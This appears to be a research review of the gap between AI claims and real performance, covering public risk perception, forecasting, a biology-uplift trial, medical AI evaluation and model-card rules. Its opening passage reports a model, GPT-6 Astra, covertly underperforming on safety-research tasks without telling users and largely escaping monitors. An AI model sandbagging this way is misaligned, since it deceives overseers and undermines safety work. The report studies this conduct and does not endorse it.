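A model may also perform below its ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The model didn't tell users it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

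The underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved work such as training models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A refusal would also have been much easier to deal with, because the researchers would have known the work wasn't done. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so other models or tasks that might have the same problem are hard to identify.

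In most of the medical and legal cases, a system failed because it couldn't do the task. GPT-6 Astra could do better work than it delivered, so its results on other research were a poor guide to the quality of its safety research. A developer who had tested it only on capabilities research would have underestimated its error rate on safety research, and one who relied on the monitors to catch the difference would have overestimated the monitors too.

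## Do inflated claims lead people to dismiss real risks?

They might, but there is little direct evidence that inflated claims about AI have changed anyone's decision about a risk. This could happen in several ways. People who believe a system is very capable may think it is unlikely to fail, and so discount warnings and incident reports. Dramatic talk about future AI may draw attention away from the harm AI does now. People disappointed by AI products may decide that every claim about AI's power, including a warning of danger, is marketing. The idea that future dangers distract from present ones has been tested best, and the results mostly don't support it.

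### Confidence in a system and reports of its failures

Someone who is sure that a system works has some reason to doubt a report that it failed, since the user may be at fault or the report may be wrong. Suppose a manager is ten times as likely to receive a complaint if a system is unsafe as if it is safe. After a complaint, a manager who had thought there was a 20% chance that the system was unsafe should raise that estimate to 71%. One who started at 1% should raise it to only 9%, and may well ignore the complaint. Both managers have reasoned correctly, but if the 1% came from an inflated claim in an advertisement, that claim has led the second manager to dismiss a real warning.

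Driving research supports part of this account. Singer and Jenness found that materials stressing a car's abilities can lead drivers to overestimate it, but they didn't test whether those drivers would then discount a crash report. Michigan was slow to clear a man whom its fraud algorithm had falsely accused. Officials might have trusted the algorithm too much, or they might have been overworked.

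Other evidence suggests that people take failures seriously when they see them. Students did so when they learned that their chatbot had been wrong, and so did parents who saw a childcare chatbot make odd mistakes. But incident reports are second-hand, and the company often disputes them, as OpenAI did with the test of ChatGPT Health.

Surveys can show whether people who trust AI also want less regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the US to study how trust in AI and its makers relates to support for slowing or banning some AI. Even a strong link would not show that trust makes people discount warnings, because someone who dislikes regulation for other reasons may also trust companies more. A direct test would give only some people an inflated accuracy figure for an AI system, show everyone the same report of an incident involving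 it, and record who kept using it.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from harms such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that used that scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

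| Experiment (2024) | Participants | What people rated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, US | 3,000 | AI's capability to cause the harms (1–5) | +0.18 |
| May, US and UK | 3,000 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 |
| May, US and UK | 3,000 | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 |
| June, US | 4,800 | AI's capability to cause the harms (1–5) | +0.12 |
| June, US | 4,800 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 |
| June, US | 4,800 | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 |

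Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in June. The simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter much even if it is real. The only change that clearly survived the correction was the rise in February, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

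*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding and objects only to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used to publicise it. The title suggests a plausible explanation, that someone who begins to worry about one danger from AI may become more alert to others.

The experiments measured attitudes right after a short reading, and a participant could raise one rating without lowering another. A regulator with ten inspectors has to choose, because an inspector can't examine biased hiring software while working on catastrophic risks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how institutions divide their money and staff. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

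In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose that category. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth, although specialists ranked it only 20th for severity. Catastrophic risks were not these experts' only concern, but the study can't show what they would have chosen if they had heard fewer warnings about catastrophe.

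### Warnings as marketing

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Some commentators thought such warnings were marketing stunts. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of disaster win press coverage and impress investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat.

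In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes the best case that hype itself is dangerous. He believes AI could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. But he complains that executives and researchers keep announcing a 10% or 20% chance of extinction without evidence, that journalists repeat the numbers, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. When a real catastrophe approaches, people may suspect that the warning is meant to promote a share sale.

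He also points out that earlier warnings have not come true, but this is weak evidence against them. If there were a 10% chance of disaster over ten years, spread evenly, there would be about a 97% chance of no disaster in the first three years. Such warnings are therefore very hard to test by waiting, so it is reasonable to ask the people who issue them how the disaster would happen.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), by contrast, gives good evidence that the warnings are sincere. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he left.

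Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even sincere warnings can help sell AI, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds more than able to handle office email. Alexander shows that the warnings didn't begin as a sales tactic, but that isn't enough to refute Serazio, who says they help sales whether or not anyone intends it. Listeners need evidence about the systems to judge whether a warning is true, because they can't tell from the speaker's motives or the effect on sales.

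Most Americans seem to distrust AI companies without dismissing the danger. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. But neither poll can show how many more people would be worried if AI products had never disappointed them.

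People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 US voters in which 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how extinction warnings relate to their own lives. If so, more accurate advertising would do little to make people act on those warnings.

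People may not need to believe in catastrophe to support safeguards. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Messages that relied on other people's warnings had failed to make those risks seem plausible, possibly because people dismissed the warnings as hype, or because they found the argument weak.

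Governments can also decline to act for reasons unrelated to hype. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Most US voters think his administration and Congress don't take the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The poll measures voters' opinion of the government's attitude and doesn't show that past hype caused that attitude. Researchers would need evidence that disappointment with AI products had changed a vote, a budget or a safeguard, and none of these polls and message tests provides it.

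### The cost of dismissing every claim

Anyone who treated all claims about AI's power as sales talk would have made poor forecasts recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

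Todd's results may overstate how wrong people were, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were roughly right for most benchmarks. The clear exception was a cybersecurity test, on which AI did 20 percentage points better than expected.

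Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very rapid progress. They estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year's predicted progress takes about 18 months.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 (median reported by Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
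| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for AI at the end of 2026 was lower than the other survey's median forecast for the end of 2025, but he still expected more than most of his own panel. Whether forecasters were right about FrontierMath therefore depends heavily on which forecasters one considers.

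Dismissing a forecast because of who made it can leave people unprepared. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself didn't expect AI to reach its current FrontierMath score until around 2030. If a dangerous ability had arrived that early, safeguards planned for 2030 would have come more than three years late.

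### Why products disappoint while AI advances

An AI product can do better than forecasters expected and still fall short of its advertising. Suppose forecasters expect AI to do 50% of a task correctly, a vendor advertises 90%, and the product achieves 70%. The forecasters were too pessimistic, even though the vendor misled its buyers.

The systems are often different too. Todd's forecasts are mostly about the best models available, while a hospital may be running software that is several years old, such as the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A new model's success in mathematics doesn't make the old software's alarms more accurate.

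Researchers also rarely test models in use. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Rudzicz describes a cycle in which an impressive demonstration leads a hospital to run a pilot, the pilot runs into practical problems, and the backlash turns people against AI in general. The backlash can also do harm, for example by delaying eye screening for people with diabetes who have no specialist nearby. The cycle is plausible, but Rudzicz doesn't measure how often a failed pilot leads a hospital to reject a different tool that works.

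Medical start-ups have a financial reason to overpromise. AlgoSoc's *The expectation game* (2026) explains that they need investors' money for years before a prototype reaches patients. When clinical products prove too hard to sell, developers often turn to consumer health apps, which face fewer rules. Inflated promises can therefore lead to less-tested software reaching more people. Kintsugi, which analysed voices for signs of illness, went bankrupt, and its chief executive said that start-ups couldn't afford to build AI for healthcare. Such a bankruptcy is some evidence about the market but very little evidence of how capable AI is.

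### A dangerous skill on paper and in the laboratory

The gap between tests and practice also affects how seriously to take warnings about biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs also help novices in a real laboratory.

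For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading LLMs of the time. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

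The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect of LLMs precisely, so this is a less clear case of hype than it looks. The results are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the trial doesn't rule out their forecast that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 2.25. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that LLMs raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, although no benefit was also plausible.

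Still, the computer-based tests showed a more than threefold gain, so they probably exaggerated how much LLMs helped in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models improve and people get better at using them.

A precautionary decision should take account of every plausible effect, including unlikely ones. As an invented example, suppose an attack that would kill a million people has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and there is a 70% chance that LLMs make no difference to that risk and a 30% chance that they double it. The expected harm from LLMs is then 0.3 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 30 deaths a year. A cheap safeguard could easily be worthwhile even though LLMs most likely don't change the risk. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature*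 editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday", sums up this reasoning in its title.

A low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't justify every restriction. A filter that blocked many legitimate biologists could delay treatments and cause more deaths than it prevented. With such uncertain evidence, it makes sense to start with safeguards that do little harm to ordinary users and are easy to remove, and to repeat the trial with newer models. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without LLMs, the new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting that LLMs had doubled the rate.

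## Which evaluation practices narrowed the gap?

Silent running and local tuning have the clearest record of narrowing the gap, because in documented cases they exposed faults that people then fixed. Randomised trials have narrowed it mostly by replacing broad claims with smaller ones that the evidence supports. Monitoring after deployment is widely recommended, but there is little evidence of how well it works.

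The table lists the main practices, starting with the one furthest from real use.

| Practice | What it can catch | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | A model that works only on its developers' data | Access to another site's records | Faults in live data, and how people use the output |
| Silent running (the tool scores live cases but nobody sees the output) | Differences between stored and live data | Months of waiting for outcomes | How people respond |
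| Local validation and tuning | A threshold that doesn't suit the site | Enough local cases with known outcomes | Changes that come later |
| Tests with real users | Advice that people ignore, misread or get too late | Staff time and repeated redesign | Often, whether patients do better |
| Randomised trials | A benefit that never reaches patients | Thousands of patients, sometimes years | Rare harms and later versions |
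| Monitoring after deployment | Changes after an update or a shift in patients | Audits that never end | What would have happened without the tool |

### External validation

External validation showed that Epic had overstated the performance of its first sepsis model. The second version performed much better, though external validation does not fully explain the improvement.

For many products, the only thing on record is whether anyone has done external validation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software that looks for disease in eye images, found external validation of LumineticsCore in multiple countries and none of OphtAI. A buyer can learn from this which product has more evidence behind it, but not whether any maker changed its product or its claims as a result of validation.

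### Silent running

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented practice for narrowing the gap. The researchers had built a model to predict, from ultrasound images, which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as blocked.

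The team first suspected differences in the patients, because the new ones were younger and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped, with an AUROC of 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC on the same patients rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on a further group of new patients. More testing on the original images would not have revealed this problem, because they were all JPEGs.

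The repair did not fully restore the model's performance. In the last group, the model caught 97% of the blocked kidneys but wrongly flagged 46% of the others, compared with 31% in development. Because only 75 of the 711 kidneys were blocked, only about one in five flagged kidneys was actually blocked.

Most silent trials report less than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported metrics such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the patients' actual conditions at that site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the CANAIRI project is writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

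A silent run can also estimate how much a tool might add. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) suggests counting the collapsed lungs that radiologists missed and the silent AI flagged, then dividing by all confirmed cases. Five such cases out of 100 confirmed would give 5%. This is an upper limit on the tool's benefit, because radiologists who saw the flags would probably dismiss some of them.

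### Local validation and tuning

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a commercial breast-screening AI that needed a new threshold. When researchers ran it on about 56,000 past screens from a Scottish service, its AUROC was 0.95. But at the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled 48% of the women for more tests, compared with the 5% the service had recalled.

A new threshold helped until the mammography machines got a software upgrade, after which the AI's recall rate roughly tripled even though the AI hadn't changed. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, which lowered the recall rate to 13%. The College says this matched clinical expectations, but it was more than twice the service's own rate. With the new thresholds, the AI would also have missed more cancers, flagging 277 of the 303 that the service had found, compared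 with 298 at the preset threshold.

This kind of tuning takes a lot of data. The first new threshold required 16,204 past screens, including 200 confirmed cancers, and the upgrade required finding 35 more cancers.

Local tests can also lower expectations. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study* reports that AI at a breast screening unit in Derby and Burton recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes what appears to be the same test, in which radiologists flagged eight cancers that the AI didn't, and the AI found none that the radiologists had missed.

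That is a good reason not to let this AI read mammograms alone, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The AI flagged 1,135 cases where the radiologists disagreed, and only one of these women had further imaging. If the AI was right about any of the others, nobody would have known until the cancer caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening.

### Tests with real users

Bean and colleagues' chatbot experiment showed how much a test with real users can reveal, but it hasn't led to an improved chatbot that has been retested. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, redesigned its tool after seeing how staff used it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the process.

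The first version of Penda's assistant, AI Consult, used an LLM to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician pressed a button. In an audit of 100 cases, reviewers gave 85 of its responses a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

Penda made the second version check the notes automatically and interrupt only for serious problems. Alerts that arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. Alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but far too frequent, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

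Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

The result calls for caution because several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on the grader, rising from 13% to 22% when GPT-4.1 did the grading. A developer who used an LLM as the judge to save money would have overstated that benefit by about two-thirds.

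### A randomised trial in the same clinics

A randomised trial of almost the same tool did not show the improvement in patients' health that fewer errors in the notes should bring. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

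The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and correctly added that it wasn't statistically significant, but few readers would have guessed the direction of the raw result.

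The trial confirmed that clinicians with AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but whether their patients recover more often remains unproven. Finding out will be expensive because treatment seldom fails in primary care. A co-author told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Some of the possible benefit may have been lost because of how clinicians responded to the alerts. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 serious alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28%.

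### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial is the best example of replacing a claim about accuracy with one about outcomes. Tests on stored mammograms measure how well AI ranks them by likelihood of cancer. Several products do this well, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* lists three with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.93 on Norwegian data. But a high AUROC doesn't show whether one radiologist with AI can safely replace two without it.

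Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to mammography screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists.

Sánchez recounts that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. That difference could have been due to chance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not got worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later figures as 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase.

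Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. There were 12% fewer interval cancers (those found between screenings) with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The higher sensitivity with AI is less reassuring than it sounds, because it would have risen in the same way if the extra cancers found at screening were too slow-growing ever to cause harm. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at the other group's 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening.

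Radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers). The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or never. It is fairly encouraging that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, which are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), though these differences could be due to chance. If the AI group has fewer cancers at its next screening, that would be good evidence that AI had found dangerous cancers earlier.

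MASAI reported interval cancers, which are much closer than an AUROC to what patients care about, but it did not report deaths, so it doesn't yet support the claim that AI-supported screening saves lives. The trial does support the narrower claim that this way of using AI finds more cancers with less reading and without a large rise in interval cancers.

The increase in detection seems to carry over to other places. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported reading found 17% and 18% more cancers. The result for interval cancers is harder to transfer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that Swedish women are usually screened every 18 months to two years. In the UK the gap is three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow and cause symptoms.

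Other products may also do worse, as the AI in Derby and Burton did. A British trial called EDITH should help because it will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

### Monitoring after deployment

Good evidence that monitoring has caught a decline is hard to find. In the Scottish mammography case, researchers found a jump in recalls by studying archived images, and no woman's care depended on the AI. The Royal College of Radiologists nevertheless presents the case as one in which a clinical team noticed the jump.

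The College's other case involves software that measures lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. After an update, an audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. This is a strong argument for rechecking software after every update, but the College doesn't say which version was right, so it isn't clear that performance declined. It also doesn't name the product or the hospital.

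*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research on AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. Monitoring may work well in hospitals that never publish their results, but we can't tell from the literature whether it does.

A simple version of this monitoring needn't take much work. The College suggests tracking how often the AI and the radiologist disagree, and gives a rise from 3% to 8% as an example of a reason to investigate. A hospital would need about 320 cases in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, and a busy department could collect them quickly.

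The disagreement rate can be misleading if radiologists see the AI's answer before they give their own. If they come to rely on it more, disagreements will become rarer even if the AI is getting worse. A hospital could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without AI.

Tracking patients' health avoids that problem but creates others. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out that health outcomes appear late and that there is no comparison group to show whether the AI caused a change. Successful alerts can even make the model less accurate after retraining. If a sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well. A model retrained on many such records may rate similar patients as low-risk.

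### Are trials too slow for AI?

Fosset and colleagues argue that a trial usually takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. The MASAI trial, for example, began in 2021 with version 1.7 of its software. When its final results appeared in 2026, researchers were already testing version 2.1.

Some trials can be shorter. In the Kenyan trial, enrolment and follow-up together took just over three months, but the journal then took five and a half months to accept the paper. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably do better, but much of the delay that made it outdated came after follow-up ended. Researchers could reduce this delay by releasing results before peer review is complete.

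A trial can also remain useful after the model changes, because it tests a way of working as well as the software. A hospital can partly check whether the new version is similar enough to the old one by running both on the same stored cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* made this comparison in Norway with what appears to be MASAI's software. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read falls from 12.9% to 6.5%.

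Detection of interval cancers, which radiologists miss, did not improve (45.0% and 44.5%), so the update made the AI better only at spotting cancers that radiologists already find. A hospital could reasonably apply MASAI's results to the new version, but it shouldn't expect the update to reduce interval cancers. Stored cases also can't show whether radiologists will check a better AI's results less carefully.

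Some researchers would let the model change during the trial. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes treating the model, its users and its updates as one system and comparing that system with ordinary care. Fosset and colleagues draw on platform trials, in which researchers can add and drop treatments as they go. Researchers could add a new version of the model to such a trial without restarting it.

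These designs would be faster, but their results can be harder to interpret. Suppose one version cuts errors by 20% and its replacement raises them by 10%. A trial that gave each version to half of the AI group and reported only the average would find a 5% cut, and the hospital would be left using the harmful version. Researchers would need to report results for each version separately, which requires more patients. Rosenthal and colleagues think continuous updating suits note-writing better than image-based diagnosis or surgical robots. They also observe that few hospitals update their deployed models, so the objection about speed applies less to hospital tools than to chatbots.

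Staged release is easier to arrange. Penda gave its assistant to half of its clinicians first, and the other half provided a comparison at little extra cost. A hospital could do the same with each major update, after testing it on stored cases and running it silently for a few weeks. Small early stages can still miss rare harms. If 1,000 patients go through the first stage and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Among a million patients, that would mean up to about 3,000 people seriously harmed, so the hospital would have to keep monitoring for harm after the full release.

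## Which disclosure practices changed what people believed or did?

The best evidence is for disclosures to users. In randomised experiments, people followed fewer wrong answers from an AI when the answers expressed doubt, or when people had to think before relying on it. The evidence on disclosure to hospitals is much weaker. Device makers have published slightly more information, but nobody has shown that a hospital bought a different tool or checked one more closely as a result. Government enforcement has made companies change their claims about accuracy, but nobody appears to have measured whether their customers then expected less.

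### Model cards in hospital software

The main US attempt to inform hospitals about predictive AI was HTI-1, a 2024 rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, also called ASTP for a time). It applies to developers who want federal certification for their health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all nonfederal US hospitals use certified software.

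Since January 2025, developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software, such as a sepsis alert, have had to provide a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the cards cover 31 items, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its training data, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers must also show that they manage the tool's risks.

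HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum accuracy. A developer with no external validation to report could state that the information was unavailable, which would still have given a buyer a reason to test the tool locally. The rule covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a hospital that bought a separate model from another company had no right to a card.

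A card listing the inputs to Epic's first sepsis model might have helped, because it would have shown that the model used antibiotic orders. The hospital would still have needed someone who understood why this mattered, and only tests on patients' records could have shown how much.

Published figures also let others check a developer's claims. Patel and colleagues could compare the performance of Epic's tools with the company's own results only where Epic had documented a figure, and they had no such figure for one of the seven tools.

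### The decision to drop model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model cards and the risk management duty. It issued the final rule on 26 October 2026, and both requirements end on 28 December. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It dropped the cards even though a large majority of the public comments opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic.

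In a comment letter on the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) listed ONC's four reasons and disputed each of them:

- Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and there was no public evidence that anyone had opened one.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies that make health AI did not have to provide cards.
- Removing the requirement would reduce the burden on developers and so promote innovation.

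ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the cards while treating patients. But the people most likely to need them are those who choose and monitor a hospital's software, as some public comments pointed out.

A more serious objection is that the cards have no demonstrated benefits. Healthcare Dive (2025) reports that ONC knew of no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove an untested algorithm or to test one on local data. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it. Without a study of what hospitals did with the cards, the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think they had no effect.

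The California Department of Justice had no direct evidence of benefits either. In an inquiry that began in 2022, it found that many hospitals knew little about how vendors' tools worked and relied on the vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became mandatory. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and their ratings don't show whether they read model cards.

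ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) breaks this down as $108.1 million a year, indefinitely. The estimate covers every change in the rule, and the cards account for only part of it, so it doesn't settle the question.

ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. Identifying them is harder if developers don't disclose their tools' inputs.

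Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 items in their contracts. Large health systems may have enough bargaining power to get them, but small independent hospitals may not, and they are also the least likely to test models themselves.

### Records of what a tool did

People can learn things from a record of a tool's decisions that they can't learn from a description of the tool. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the project. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

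Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 out of every 38). The AI was not necessarily making errors, since a system working as intended might approve only the clearest cases and pass the rest to people. But these figures would have been a strong argument against any plan to let the AI's refusals stand without review.

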